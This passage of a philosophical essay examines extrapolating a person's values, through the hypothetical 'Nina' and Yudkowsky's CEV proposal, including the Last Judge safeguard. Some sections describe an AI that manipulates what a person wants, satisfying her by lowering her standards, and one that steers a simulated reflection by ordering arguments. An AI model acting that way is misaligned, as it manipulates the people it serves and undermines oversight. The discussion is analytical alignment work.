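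The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks a person's present and later values should both count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the whole group, so it has to consider the future selves who will live with the results. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

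Suppose Nina at thirty gives 7 points to a life without children and 4 to parenthood. If she had a child, she would later give parenthood 9, but if she didn't, she would still give the childless life 7. At twenty, when she was saving for a family house, she would have given the childless life 3 and parenthood 8.

| Weight of past, present and future selves | Life without children | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
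| 0%, 50%, 50% | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 0%, 30%, 70% | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The best choice depends on the weights, and Pettigrew admits that his account leaves a lot of room for choosing them. He would require some weight for future selves but allow a bit more for the present self. The calculation also assumes that 9 points from a devoted mother mean the same as 9 points from the woman she used to be, which would be hard to check.

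Pettigrew's proposal is about how to choose, and it doesn't imply that Nina secretly wants a child now. It also raises a problem for counting whatever values she ends up with, because her choices can change those values. He cites research by Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. If Nina emigrated, her later approval of the move would be as doubtful as her gratitude for whichever upbringing her parents had chosen.

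### Wanting to value something more

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often come to new values gradually and partly on purpose, a process she calls aspiration. A man who finds classical music boring might sign up for a class because he suspects he is missing something. He can't yet explain what is good about the music, and he may need the promise of a chocolate bar to stay awake through a symphony. He knows his present reason for listening is incomplete, and he hopes eventually to find a better one in the music itself.

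If Callard is right, a choice like Nina's is less of a leap than Paul suggests. Couples often spend years thinking about children, looking after other people's and picturing family life before they have their own. Someone who does this because they want to learn to love a child has already begun to care about what they will later value. That gives an extrapolator a reason to count the later value, because it is part of a change the person was trying to make.

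This reason doesn't apply to Nina, who isn't trying to become a mother, or to someone who takes a well-paid job to clear their debts and slowly becomes fond of money. Even the music student's wish doesn't guarantee that he will succeed. If he still finds symphonies dull after five years, he may have learned that he doesn't like them, or he may need a better teacher.

### When the younger self objects

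The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case in which a young man distrusts his later values. A nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it.

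Treating the older man's wish as the younger man's extrapolated volition would be strange, since the younger man was trying to prevent exactly this change. The older man has more experience, but he may also have got used to good wine and made friends with other landowners.

His younger self could be wrong too. Suppose a neighbour gave away an estate, and moneylenders took it from the peasants within three years. If the older man says this is why he changed his mind, he has a reason that could have persuaded him at 25. Knowing this then would not have made him want to keep the estate for himself, but he might still have given up the land in a way that kept it from the moneylenders.

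### Thirty years of life and thirty years of thought

The same kind of test can separate what Nina learns with age from what merely happens to her. Suppose she cares much more about security at sixty. She may have watched friends lose their savings and learned how quickly it can happen. She may have a bad back that rules out jobs she could once have relied on. Or she may have become more cautious without knowing why. Her extrapolated volition at thirty should take account of what she learned from her friends' losses. Her bad back gives her a good reason to be careful at sixty, and perhaps a reason to plan ahead at thirty, but not to live at thirty as though she already had it. The unexplained caution is an improvement only if she would welcome it after thinking it over.

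Thirty years of good reflection would also give Nina much that ordinary ageing doesn't. She could hear the best arguments against her views, remember them all, and talk at length with people who had chosen lives she rejected. Most adults don't live like this, so the stability of their attitudes is weak evidence that those attitudes would survive reflection. The voters in Dallas, for example, shifted their views on immigration in a single weekend. If Nina still holds the same view of immigration at sixty, she may have tested it against every serious objection, or she may never have spoken to anyone who disagreed.

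## Small steps and different routes: how far extrapolation could go

Thirty years of good reflection would change Nina's mind gradually. She might hear an argument, adjust a few opinions, and carry on with her life until the next one. Each adjustment could seem minor at the time, but after enough of them she could have values that would astonish her today.

### How small changes add up

Suppose Nina scores a very large number of ways her life could go, such as running a village school or sailing round the world, and scores them all again after a month of reflection. The correlation between the two sets of scores shows how similar her old and new values are. (The correlations for ageing adults compared many people on one trait, whereas this one compares many options for one person.)

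If the correlation is 0.97, the score of a typical option changes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and she may hardly notice. Now suppose that every month brings another change of this size, and that the changes are independent, so none of them tends to continue or undo an earlier one. The correlations then multiply:

correlation after n steps = 0.97ⁿ

After 20 steps, the correlation with her present values is about 0.54, and after 50 it is about 0.22.

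The changes could add up faster if they weren't independent. A correlation can be pictured as the angle between two arrows, where 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A correlation of 0.97 is an angle of about 14 degrees. If every step turned Nina's values further in the same direction, seven steps would take them past a right angle, and thirteen would almost exactly reverse them. Real changes would rarely line up like this, but someone who finds one kind of argument persuasive may well be persuaded by the next one like it.

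Her reflection might instead keep bringing her back to the same views. Suppose each option has a settled score that further thought never changes, and her actual score is the settled one plus a temporary departure from it. Each step removes part of the old departure and adds a new one. If c is the share of the variation in her scores that comes from the settled part, and k is the fraction of a departure that survives each step, then:

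correlation after n steps = c + (1 − c)kⁿ

The table compares three cases, with k chosen so that the first step always gives 0.97.

| Steps | No settled scores | Settled scores are half the variation (k = 0.94) | Settled scores are four-fifths (k = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

After one step the three cases look identical, so one month of reflection could not show which of them describes Nina. Weekend experiments have the same limitation.

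A fixed point doesn't guarantee that she stays close to her present values either. The table assumes that she is already moving around her settled views. If reflection instead pulled her towards views she has never held, she would move a long way before stopping, though every version of her would stop in the same place.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

Requiring each version of a person to approve the next may not keep an extrapolation on course. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an example. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. But he accepts $1 million for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, since he would still be a firm pacifist and could give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again, and if he keeps accepting, he could become willing to murder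 even though he approved each change.

Gandhi might decide beforehand to stop after five pills. But when he decides about the sixth, he has only 95% of his original pacifism and would be comfortable with 90%. If every version of him is willing to become five points less pacifist than he is, Gandhi ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi. The original Gandhi would have refused the whole series, even though no version accepted more than a small change.

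Alexander notes that the passage of time can have the same effect as the pill. A man playing a computer game at midnight decides that ten more minutes won't hurt, makes the same decision at 12:10, and is still playing at sunrise.

He suggests choosing a limit in advance and setting a penalty for crossing it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the later Gandhi will want to move it, so it has to bind him. Gandhi could also treat the first pill as a decision about the entire series and refuse it, but then he would give up $5 million he could have taken safely.

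LessWrong's rule would exclude the pill from an extrapolation because it changes Gandhi without giving him a reason. But good reasons can have side effects. Suppose Nina reads a sensible essay about not letting friends take advantage of her. She learns something from it, but it also makes her slightly less fond of her friends and so more receptive to a harsher essay on the same theme. If each version of Nina only has to approve the next, this could continue until she has no friends left. Requiring the present Nina to approve every step would prevent that, but it might also block changes whose value she can't yet appreciate.

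Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, applied the example to CEV. A commenter on the post considered letting the first and last versions of a person communicate only in written if-then statements with probabilities attached. The commenter wasn't sure whether this would rule out brainwashing, or how many racists it would convince that racism is wrong, and added that perhaps the extrapolation of some racists really doesn't lead away from racism. A check strict enough to stop manipulation could also stop a person from learning that they are wrong.

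### When the order of arguments matters

Nina's route could affect where she ends up even if she makes no mistakes. The AI researcher Nate Soares predicts that the first minds people build will be messy piles of connected parts, and that what they end up doing will depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this prediction and thinks it sounds a lot like human minds.

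For example, suppose Nina starts out thinking that 50% of her spare time should go to helping strangers rather than people close to her. One book argues for 100% and another for 0%. A book moves her halfway towards its position, but she dismisses any book whose position is more than 60 percentage points from her own.

If Nina reads the book about strangers first, she moves to 75. The other book is now 75 points away, so she dismisses it. If she reads the books in the opposite order, she moves to 25 and dismisses the book about strangers. She reads both books in either case but reaches opposite conclusions. Reading them again would widen the gap, moving her to 87.5 in the first case and 12.5 in the second.

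The chained-step model gives a similar result without any dismissed books. If two copies of Nina each take 20 independent steps, their values will correlate at 0.54 with hers but at about 0.30 (0.54 × 0.54) with each other's. In Yudkowsky's terms, the spread is considerable. If settled scores accounted for half of the variation, the copies' values would correlate with each other at about 0.54.

A sensible Nina might notice that the order of the books was influencing her and try to correct for it. Carlsmith considers whether human reflection would steer away from conclusions that depend on the route, but points out that this is an empirical guess, and a convenient one. Nina would also have to choose a correction. Averaging the two results would put her back at 50, which treats the books equally even if one has better arguments.

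### Telling insight from mind-hacking

Excluding bad influences might reduce the number of possible routes, but people can disagree about which influences are bad. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, even though it contains no false claims or logical errors. Nina, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. She now regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes.

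A machine that produces intense bliss raises the same problem. People who have used it usually come to think that time in the machine is the best thing in life. It may have given them an addiction that they approve of, or they may have discovered how good an experience can be, as people do on a first trip abroad or when they fall in love. Nina could accurately predict that she would agree with them after using it and still not know whether to count that opinion.

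If a speaker convinced Nina that two plus two is five, she could check the arithmetic. There may be no similar check on what she should want for its own sake. One test rejects any influence that would work whatever its message was. A flashing pattern that could make her want anything at all fails this test. Growing up somewhere also fails, because Nina would have become attached to a different town and family if she had been born there, yet most people wouldn't want to lose such attachments. The novel passes because it persuades people by what it contains, even though people fear its influence.

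### Who chooses the procedure

Nina could settle such cases by choosing the procedure herself and excluding the novel or the machine if she doesn't want them to count. But her present views about reflection may be mistaken too. A member of a strict sect might want his extrapolation to exclude everything that could weaken his faith, and his extrapolated self would then never find out whether the faith was true. Outsiders would probably say he wouldn't choose this procedure if he knew more.

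That suggests letting a better-informed version of him choose. But someone has to decide how to produce that version, and if he would need further improvement before he would choose that procedure, the problem repeats. A committee would face a similar problem if it tried to choose its voting system by a vote under the best voting system, because it would first have to know which system is best.

The resulting person's approval is far too weak a test for deciding which procedures to accept, even though it could stop the regress. A skilled brainwasher could turn Nina into someone who cares only about paperclips and is deeply grateful for the treatment.

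A third approach is to find a procedure that is best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Facts alone don't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things a person wants, so the obvious candidate, giving people full information, isn't enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, lists several choices that remain open, including how much weight to give first intuitions compared with simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from their starting point a person is willing to go. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because these have often turned out to be true, but that doesn't give Nina a reason to want simple things.

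The amount of reflection is also arbitrary. Someone could define Nina's volition as what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step. A critic could always ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another group to check the checkers. This matters if the procedure is supposed to define what she really wants, but less so to an AI or a friend who only wants to help her, because they can stop when further checking no longer changes their advice.

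### What the possible selves might agree on

Checking would stop changing the advice if most reasonable procedures led to similar results. Even if they didn't, the possible versions of Nina might agree about a great deal. Some may want to live by the sea and others in the mountains, but probably none of them wants to spend her life doing something harmful and pointless.

The chained-step model gives a rough idea of which wants would survive. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and Nina now rates a future three standard deviations below average. After 20 steps, only about 3% of her possible selves would rate it above average. If she now rates a future one standard deviation below average, about 26% of them would. So nearly all of these selves would avoid what she finds dreadful today, while many of her milder preferences could go either way. But after 50 steps, about a quarter of them would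 rate even the dreadful future above average.

Disagreement about the details doesn't make everything uncertain. Nina could have no single extrapolated volition and still be clearly wrong to drink bleach. If all her possible selves would choose lives that she would think wonderful, she might be happy for someone to pick one of those lives at random.

Tolerance is reasonable when the results differ in ways Nina doesn't much mind. It is less comforting if one possible self would have children and another would not, or if some would love the bliss machine and others would destroy it. In such cases, an extrapolator could report that the question is open and leave it to Nina, whose choice would partly determine which person she becomes.

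### Ordinary choices and extreme ones

The bleach case that people agree about is also a familiar kind of case. Carlsmith quotes Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between two particular stations, passengers can take any line because they all go the same way, but further on the lines split and end on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems similarly support the same conclusions about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit the same everyday judgements. Taken to extremes, one system might imply filling the universe with rats on heroin, and another might imply having everyone sing hymns for ever inside giant gemstones.

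The post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that if you know someone is a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian or a utilitarian, you can tell little about whether they are polite to their neighbours, more about how they vote, and most about how they would redesign the universe. One commenter replied that extrapolation would mostly deal with particular situations people would live through, rather than their grand ideals. That would help with someone who praises a harsh utopia but would hate living in it, though not with someone who tried it and still liked it.

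This can happen within one person too. Nina wants to enjoy herself and to get what she wants. One possible self might come to care only about pleasure, and another only about satisfied desires. Forethought points out that many improvements today, such as better health, are good on both views. With enough technology, though, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second self would consider empty.

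How much this matters depends partly on how many options there are. Suppose an AI can offer Nina a million different futures and chooses the one that her extrapolated self likes best. The two selves' scores each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between them. Then:

present score = r × extrapolated score + remainder

The remainder averages zero whatever the extrapolated score is. The highest of a million extrapolated scores averages about 4.86, so the chosen future has an expected present score of r × 4.86.

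| Correlation between the two selves | Expected present score of the chosen future | Futures that present Nina would score higher than this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.37 | About 6 |
| 0.54 | 2.62 | About 4,300 |
| 0.22 | 1.07 | About 142,000 |

So even after 20 steps, when the correlation has dropped to 0.54, Nina would typically rate the chosen future above 99% of the alternatives. The more futures the AI can choose from, the better the result tends to be by both selves' standards.

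This reassuring result depends on the shape of the bell curve. Suppose instead that the two selves agree exactly about all but 100 of the million futures. Those 100 contain something, such as an experience nobody has had yet, that present Nina doesn't care about but matters enormously to her extrapolated self. In these futures, the extrapolated score is the present score plus an amount, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 10.

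The correlation between the two selves' scores across all million futures is now 0.995. Yet the extrapolated self's favourite will almost certainly be one of the unusual 100, with an extra amount of about 25, and its expected present score is only 0.25. Present Nina would think it barely better than a future picked at random. It could be far worse if the extrapolated self got what she wanted by giving up things Nina now loves.

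Carlsmith calls this pattern "extremal Goodhart". A slightly wrong measure of what someone values may work well for ordinary options, but an optimiser that searches much more widely can reach options where the measure no longer tracks what the person values. He doesn't think this proves that small differences in values are always disastrous, because it leaves open when and why the measure would fail. He also cites a doubt raised by Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. A face drawn without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems trained to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Perhaps extrapolated selves would also differ from present ones mostly in ways that do little harm.

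A simple precaution is to let the extrapolated self choose only from futures that present Nina scores at 2 or more. About 23,000 of the million would qualify, including perhaps two of the unusual ones, and she would think any of them very good. But her present scores may rest on false beliefs. Under a rule like this, a man who was sure that his glass of bleach was water and that the water on offer was poison would keep the bleach.

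### The debate about convergence

If every reasonable route led to nearly the same values, Nina's choice of route would hardly matter. Yudkowsky did not assume this always happens, but his 2004 proposal depends on enough convergence for the AI to do something useful.

The 2026 post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* accepts that people might diverge radically as they reflect, but argues that most of them, including those others call evil, would still want a world full of happy and interesting lives. Rulers like Putin do many terrible things to stay in power, and wouldn't need to if their power were secure. They also have friends, people they love, and much the same sense of beauty as everyone else. So an extrapolation might remove a good deal of cruelty without making everybody agree.

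Commenters were less sure. Some people seem to enjoy power over others for its own sake. A religious zealot may at first want sinners to suffer because God wants it, and still want it after losing his faith. One commenter thought cruelty was a standard part of human nature, and another replied that people might still reliably abandon it on reflection. The disagreement is largely about what people would want after such reflection, which nobody has tested.

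Carlsmith calls the idea that most people's values would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He notes that Yudkowsky has treated a future of people in experience machines as nearly worthless, while some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome it. Yudkowsky has also argued that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but does not correct its goals in the same way, so reflection can settle on many different consistent sets of goals. Carlsmith sees no reason this wouldn't apply to people. Even two people who care only about pleasure could settle on slightly different kinds, and each might think a universe devoted to the other's kind a terrible waste. Still, he expects that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

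Forethought's essay also argues against expecting much convergence. People now agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. They also face pressure to conform. In 1890, after the American government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president reported a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Above all, people have done very little reflecting so far. Two walkers who set off from the same spot will be close together after ten metres whatever directions they choose, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

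AI advisers could remove some disagreements by correcting factual errors and faulty reasoning. Forethought doubts that this would be enough for people to converge, because people who make no such errors can still differ over which experiences are best or how to trade one good against another. If there were an objectively correct morality, convergence would be more likely, but people might learn what it required and not want to do it. All of Nina's possible selves could then hold the same moral beliefs and still want different lives.

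Most of these arguments compare different people, and some are weaker when applied to two versions of the same person. Nina's possible selves share her genes, her memories and thirty years of habits, so they have much more in common than Putin and a Mormon do. But a shared starting point doesn't determine which kind of pleasure is best or how to weigh her career against her friends. Her possible selves might therefore agree broadly but disagree about many details, some of which could matter a lot if an AI were designing her future around them.

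One argument for trusting reflection anyway is that Nina has nothing to lose. If the routes converge, she would miss something important by keeping her present values, and if they don't, no result is better than any other. The argument is reasonable where she has no firm view. For example, if she wants to help people but has no idea whether to help a few greatly or many slightly, any thoughtful answer would be better than none.

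Where her view is firm, she does have something to lose. Reflection might end her devotion to her sister, for example, for fairly arbitrary reasons, and she could lose something precious and gain nothing. She could choose a cautious procedure that fills in the gaps in her values and leaves her convictions alone. But people also have firm convictions that they would be ashamed of if they thought longer, and the procedure would protect those too.

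### When the helper changes the person

So far the AI has only worked out what Nina would want, but an AI that helps her every day also affects what she comes to want. Suppose it plans her evenings. She currently gives an evening with a good novel 6 points and an evening of quiz shows 5. After a year of novels, she would give novels 7 and quiz shows 5. After a year of quiz shows, she would give quiz shows 9 and novels 3.

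If the AI goes by her present scores, it will choose novels. If it tries to maximise the score she gives at the end of the year, it will choose quiz shows, because that score would be 9 instead of 7. In the second case it would satisfy her by making her easier to please, like the AI that makes its programmer want iron atoms.

Telling the AI to go only by her present scores would prevent this, but it would also tie the AI to her present tastes. It could never help her to love classical music, even if she had asked it to. The AI also couldn't follow an instruction not to influence her at all. It would have to refuse almost every action, because almost any action might change her. Even asking "What would you like to do tonight?" may produce a different answer from asking "Would you like to finish your book?" If it left her evenings alone, her friends and her habits would shape her tastes instead.

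A better rule might allow the changes Nina wants now and those she would accept after hearing how the AI would bring them about. She would probably agree to music lessons and refuse a year of quiz shows intended to lower her standards. But the AI would have to explain each plan to her, and a skilful explanation could itself change her mind.

Running the extrapolation on a model of Nina avoids some of this, since nothing happens to the real Nina. But the AI still has to decide which arguments the simulated Nina hears first and when to stop. If the order matters as much as it did with the two books, those decisions could determine whether her volition favours strangers or her family, and an AI that preferred one answer could get it without lying.

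Running the extrapolation many times in different orders would be safer. Forethought expects that people with advanced AI will be able to run billions of these reflections, from different starting points and by different methods. Nina could then see which conclusions came up in nearly all the runs and which depended on the route. But she would still be hearing the results from the AI, and she might defend a conclusion it had misreported, as the people in the Swedish park gave fluent reasons for moral opinions that someone else had slipped onto their questionnaires.

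## Whether the present self must be able to recognise the result

Suppose the AI runs the extrapolation thousands of times and honestly tells Nina that nearly every version of her wants her to spend a year alone in a cabin, in silence. Nina likes crowded kitchens and has never chosen to spend even a weekend by herself, so she may reasonably ask what this plan has to do with her.

### Four tests of recognition

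A person can recognise a result as her own in stronger and weaker senses, and the silent year passes some tests but not others.

| Test | What it requires | Nina and the silent year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate agreement | She agrees as soon as she hears the result and the main facts behind it. | She laughs. |
| Agreement after explanation | She agrees once she has heard the full case. | After a month of conversations, she admits that she makes most big decisions to please whoever is in the room, and that a year alone might cure her of it. She still doesn't want to go. |
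| Understanding | She can see what the result is and why someone might want it. | She understands the plan perfectly well, which is partly why she dislikes it. |
| Acceptance of the procedure | She approves of how the AI reached the result, whatever the result is. | She read a description of the method beforehand and agreed to it. |

The first three tests roughly follow Yudkowsky's scale from short to long distance. If a month of talk doesn't persuade Nina but three years would, the silent year is at medium distance. Accepting the procedure doesn't fit on the scale, because she can accept a method without knowing what result it will produce.

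Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. Nina might agree immediately to a plan she doesn't understand, just because she trusts the AI. She might also agree with a plan but object to how the AI arrived at it, as people do when they find sensible advice in a newspaper horoscope.

Each test can also give the wrong answer. Requiring immediate agreement would rule out almost any result that surprised her. Whether she agrees after an explanation depends on who explains it and how patient they are. She could understand a result and still loathe it, so a result could pass the understanding test and still make her miserable. And if accepting the procedure were enough, she would have to accept any result it produced, even one that meant nothing to her.

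### A good that leaves the person cold

Railton thought that whatever is good for a person must appeal to them to some degree, at least if they were rational and well informed, because otherwise it would be alien to them. The silent year might easily meet this requirement, since the informed Nina loves the idea. But the requirement does little to settle whether the idea must also appeal to the present Nina, who is laughing in her kitchen.

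Rosati's version gives the actual person more say, because the approval counts only if it comes under conditions she already accepts as the right ones for judging her life. If Nina cares what she would think after a month of calm and honest reflection, her approval in those conditions counts. If the AI reached its answer by giving her the memories of ten thousand hermits, she might reply that she never asked what someone with those memories would want.

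In a much more extreme thought experiment, an ordinary man called Joe gains full information through a process that enlarges his brain to the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" then shows the original Joe his ideal world, in which complicated patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrors. The mirrors are computing something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe hesitantly says it is a bit like happiness, and also compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

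Joe, who likes puppies, can choose between this world and one full of happy puppies. His extrapolated self, "galaxy Joe", warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the same process. Even so, he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

Joe could try to settle the question with an expected-value calculation. Suppose he values the puppies at 10, and the mirrors would be worth 10,000 to him if galaxy Joe is right and nothing if galaxy Joe is wrong. The mirrors would then be the better choice if galaxy Joe had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But a galaxy Joe who no longer cared about anything Joe cares about would give the same warning just as sincerely. If Joe followed this rule, he would hand his future to whichever successor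 claimed that the most value was at stake.

Developing from Joe isn't enough to entitle galaxy Joe to decide for him. A dog could also be enlarged into a mind the size of a galaxy, but few owners would let that mind decide whether to put the dog down. People may feel differently about Joe because he can reflect on his values and a dog can't, but galaxy Joe could be much further from Joe than Joe is from the dog.

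A result can be right even if the person can't understand it, just as a four-year-old can't understand a fixed-rate mortgage. But many adults understand mortgages, and some of them love the child and have no reason to deceive her. Shemmer suggests that someone the person trusts should be able to see the justification. The mortgage would therefore meet this condition, but the mirrors would not unless Joe had reason to trust someone else who understood them.

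### What Americans in 1800 would have vetoed

Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument against letting the present self reject what it doesn't like. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might be glad to learn that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed this on every state. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

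That last detail matters because a veto usually applies to a whole future. An abolitionist who could only accept or reject the year 2000 as a whole might have rejected it, including the end of slavery, because he objected to the marriages it allowed.

Yudkowsky expects people today to be in the same position. He says that something about the distant future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. Perhaps people will abandon private property, or everyone will have to become a computer upload. He uses these examples to show how shocking a change might be, not as predictions.

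If he is right, horror alone is poor evidence that a future is bad. Suppose 95% of good futures and 99% of bad ones contain something that would horrify Nina. Learning that a particular future horrifies her would barely raise the odds that it is bad. She would learn more from finding out what horrified her, how many people it hurt, and whether they objected.

The comparison with 1800 is also weaker against some tests than others. A farmer in 1800 could easily understand a marriage between a black woman and a white man, because he knew what marriage was and knew people of both races. He didn't agree with it, but he might have come to agree after years of argument and friendship with people he had been taught to look down on. The example is therefore a good reason not to require immediate agreement and to allow plenty of time for explanation, but it doesn't show that Joe should accept the mirrors.

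Yudkowsky can imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so, because otherwise he finds it hard to remember why he cares. Someone can understand the reason to trust a result without understanding the result itself. A patient may not know how a surgeon repairs a heart valve and still have an excellent reason to let her do it, because she has repaired hundreds and most of those patients are well. Galaxy Joe has no such record, and to have one he would need to have been right repeatedly about things that Joe could check.

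### How a judge's own values colour the verdict

The people who judge the changes since 1800 to be progress grew up after them. Most readers will think this judgement is correct, but a slaveholder would have said that the country had changed for the worse.

Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a very powerful AI, know that they might be mistaken, and want to avoid ruining the future. He asks what advice they would give an atheist in the same position. They couldn't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would never do it. They might instead tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate everyone's volition until the whole world sees the truth of Islam, as they assume it would.

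He would give them much the same advice, but he doesn't want them to look ahead and discover that everyone ends up an atheist, because they might then be tempted to interfere. So people with opposite beliefs can endorse the same long extrapolation while each side expects it to prove them right. If it instead proved them wrong, either side might conclude that the process had gone wrong.

Friends and relatives would have the same trouble judging one person's extrapolation. Suppose that Nina has never been religious, but her extrapolated self is a devout Catholic. Her religious aunt might say that Nina had finally become herself. Her oldest friend, an atheist, might say that the Nina she knew was gone. If Nina had started out devout and her extrapolated self were an atheist, the aunt and the friend could easily have made the opposite judgments.

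The aunt and the friend know the same facts about Nina, but the aunt remembers a girl who lit candles in churches on holiday, and the friend remembers a teenager who argued with priests. To say whether Nina has survived the change, they have to decide which of her traits are central, and they may be tempted to pick the ones they admire.

As a precaution, they could judge the process before they learn the result. The AI could tell them which facts Nina learned, how often the runs agreed, and whether any step relied on fear or exhaustion, without telling them whether she gained or lost a faith. This would make it harder for them to reject good reasoning because of its conclusion, but it would also hide useful evidence about the process. If the result were that Nina wanted to turn the solar system into paperclips, her aunt and her friend would both be right to suspect the process, even if it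 had looked sound.

Nina is no more neutral than they are. She judges the silent year as someone who likes crowded kitchens, and the extrapolation has changed that preference. Asking her future self instead wouldn't solve the problem, because that self would also have a stake in the answer.

### A strong "stop" and a weak "do this"

As the cheesecake example showed, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 to listen to distant selves mainly when they object. A warning that ruled out a narrower set of futures would need less agreement and could come from more distant selves.

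If a distant self mistakenly forbids a choice, it usually takes away much less of a person's freedom than if it mistakenly dictates one. If Nina has a thousand possible futures and a distant self rules out one, she still has 999 to choose from, but if it picks one for her, she loses the other 999.

But doing nothing can also be costly. Suppose that an action will bring Nina a benefit B if it is good for her and a harm H if it is bad, and that q is the chance that her distant self is right about it. If she is about to act and her distant self says "stop", obeying will save her H when the warning is right and cost her B when it is wrong. She should obey if:

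qH > (1 − q)B, which means q > B ÷ (B + H)

If she isn't going to act and her distant self says "do this", obeying will gain her B when the advice is right and cost her H when it is wrong. She should obey if:

qB > (1 − q)H, which means q > H ÷ (B + H)

| Action | Benefit if good | Harm if bad | Confidence needed to obey "stop" | Confidence needed to obey "do this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent brain surgery for mild shyness | 1 | 9 | 10% | 90% |
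| A job in another city | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| An antibiotic for a dangerous infection | 9 | 1 | 90% | 10% |

The numbers are invented. If Nina's distant self is right 80% of the time, the surgery fits the 2004 rule, because she should obey a "stop" and ignore a "do this". For the job, she should obey either. For the antibiotic, the rule is backwards, and she should take it even if her distant self tells her not to.

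So the asymmetry depends on what happens if Nina does nothing. It is sensible when waiting does little harm and acting is hard to undo, which is true of many decisions about what kind of person to become. Nina can go to the cabin next year, but she may not be able to reverse an operation on her brain. The asymmetry makes less sense for someone who is ill, in danger or running out of time.

The wording of advice can also hide which of the two kinds it is. "Spend a year in silence" is a "do this", but a distant self could demand the same thing by saying "stop living in constant noise". To apply the rule, somebody has to specify what counts as leaving Nina alone. The obvious choice is her present routine, but that already includes a phone that interrupts her all day, which she never exactly chose.

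Keeping options open cannot be the only aim either. An autopilot designed only to preserve the pilot's choices would never land, because landing rules out every other destination. Nina may want to marry someone, learn the cello or settle in one town, and all of these involve giving up alternatives. A distant self who could veto anything that narrowed her future could stop her from doing any of them.

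Yudkowsky himself doubted the rules within two days of writing them down. He worried that they would create so much inertia that people could never greatly improve on what the programmers first built. He kept the passage in the paper but moved the rules from the design of the first AI to a description of a possible pleasant future. He thought the first design might still include them if they didn't get in the way of changing it.

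### The Last Judge

A more direct safeguard would be to let one person, whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, look at the result before it takes effect. The programmers would choose someone exceptionally tolerant and broad-minded, show them the outcome of the extrapolation, and let them answer only 1 (go ahead) or 0 (stop).

Yudkowsky limits the judge to a single yes or no so that the judge can't design the outcome. In his terms, the judge may have an off switch but not a steering wheel. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the judge could reject a result and ask for another version, the judge would have more influence. Choosing among n versions takes log₂(n) bits, or about 1.6 bits for three versions and 4 bits for sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts at a design. He thinks anyone who needed sixteen would be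 trying designs until they got a result they liked.

For Nina, the judge could be her sister, who would see the cabin, the silent year and whatever came after it, and then approve or reject all of it. This all-or-nothing choice limits how much the sister can impose her own tastes. It also puts her in the abolitionist's position, since she might reject nine changes that Nina would love because of a tenth that she herself finds unbearable. If she could reject single changes, she could again steer the result toward her own tastes.

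The judge's task would be very hard. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees weeping parents whose infants have gone their own way, reads wise philosophical defences of letting them go, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut the AI down. He doesn't expect this scenario, but he says that if he wrote down ten such dilemmas, he would not get them all right. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each dilemma right would have only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰), if the errors were independent.

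He didn't decide whether a Last Judge was necessary. His general rule is not to trust anything until you have seen that it works better than you do, and he thought a finished theory of safe AI would show whether a human needed to check the outcome. A judge adds nothing if the AI is already better than the judge at spotting its own errors. But someone has to establish this first, and a faulty AI might pass its own inspection.

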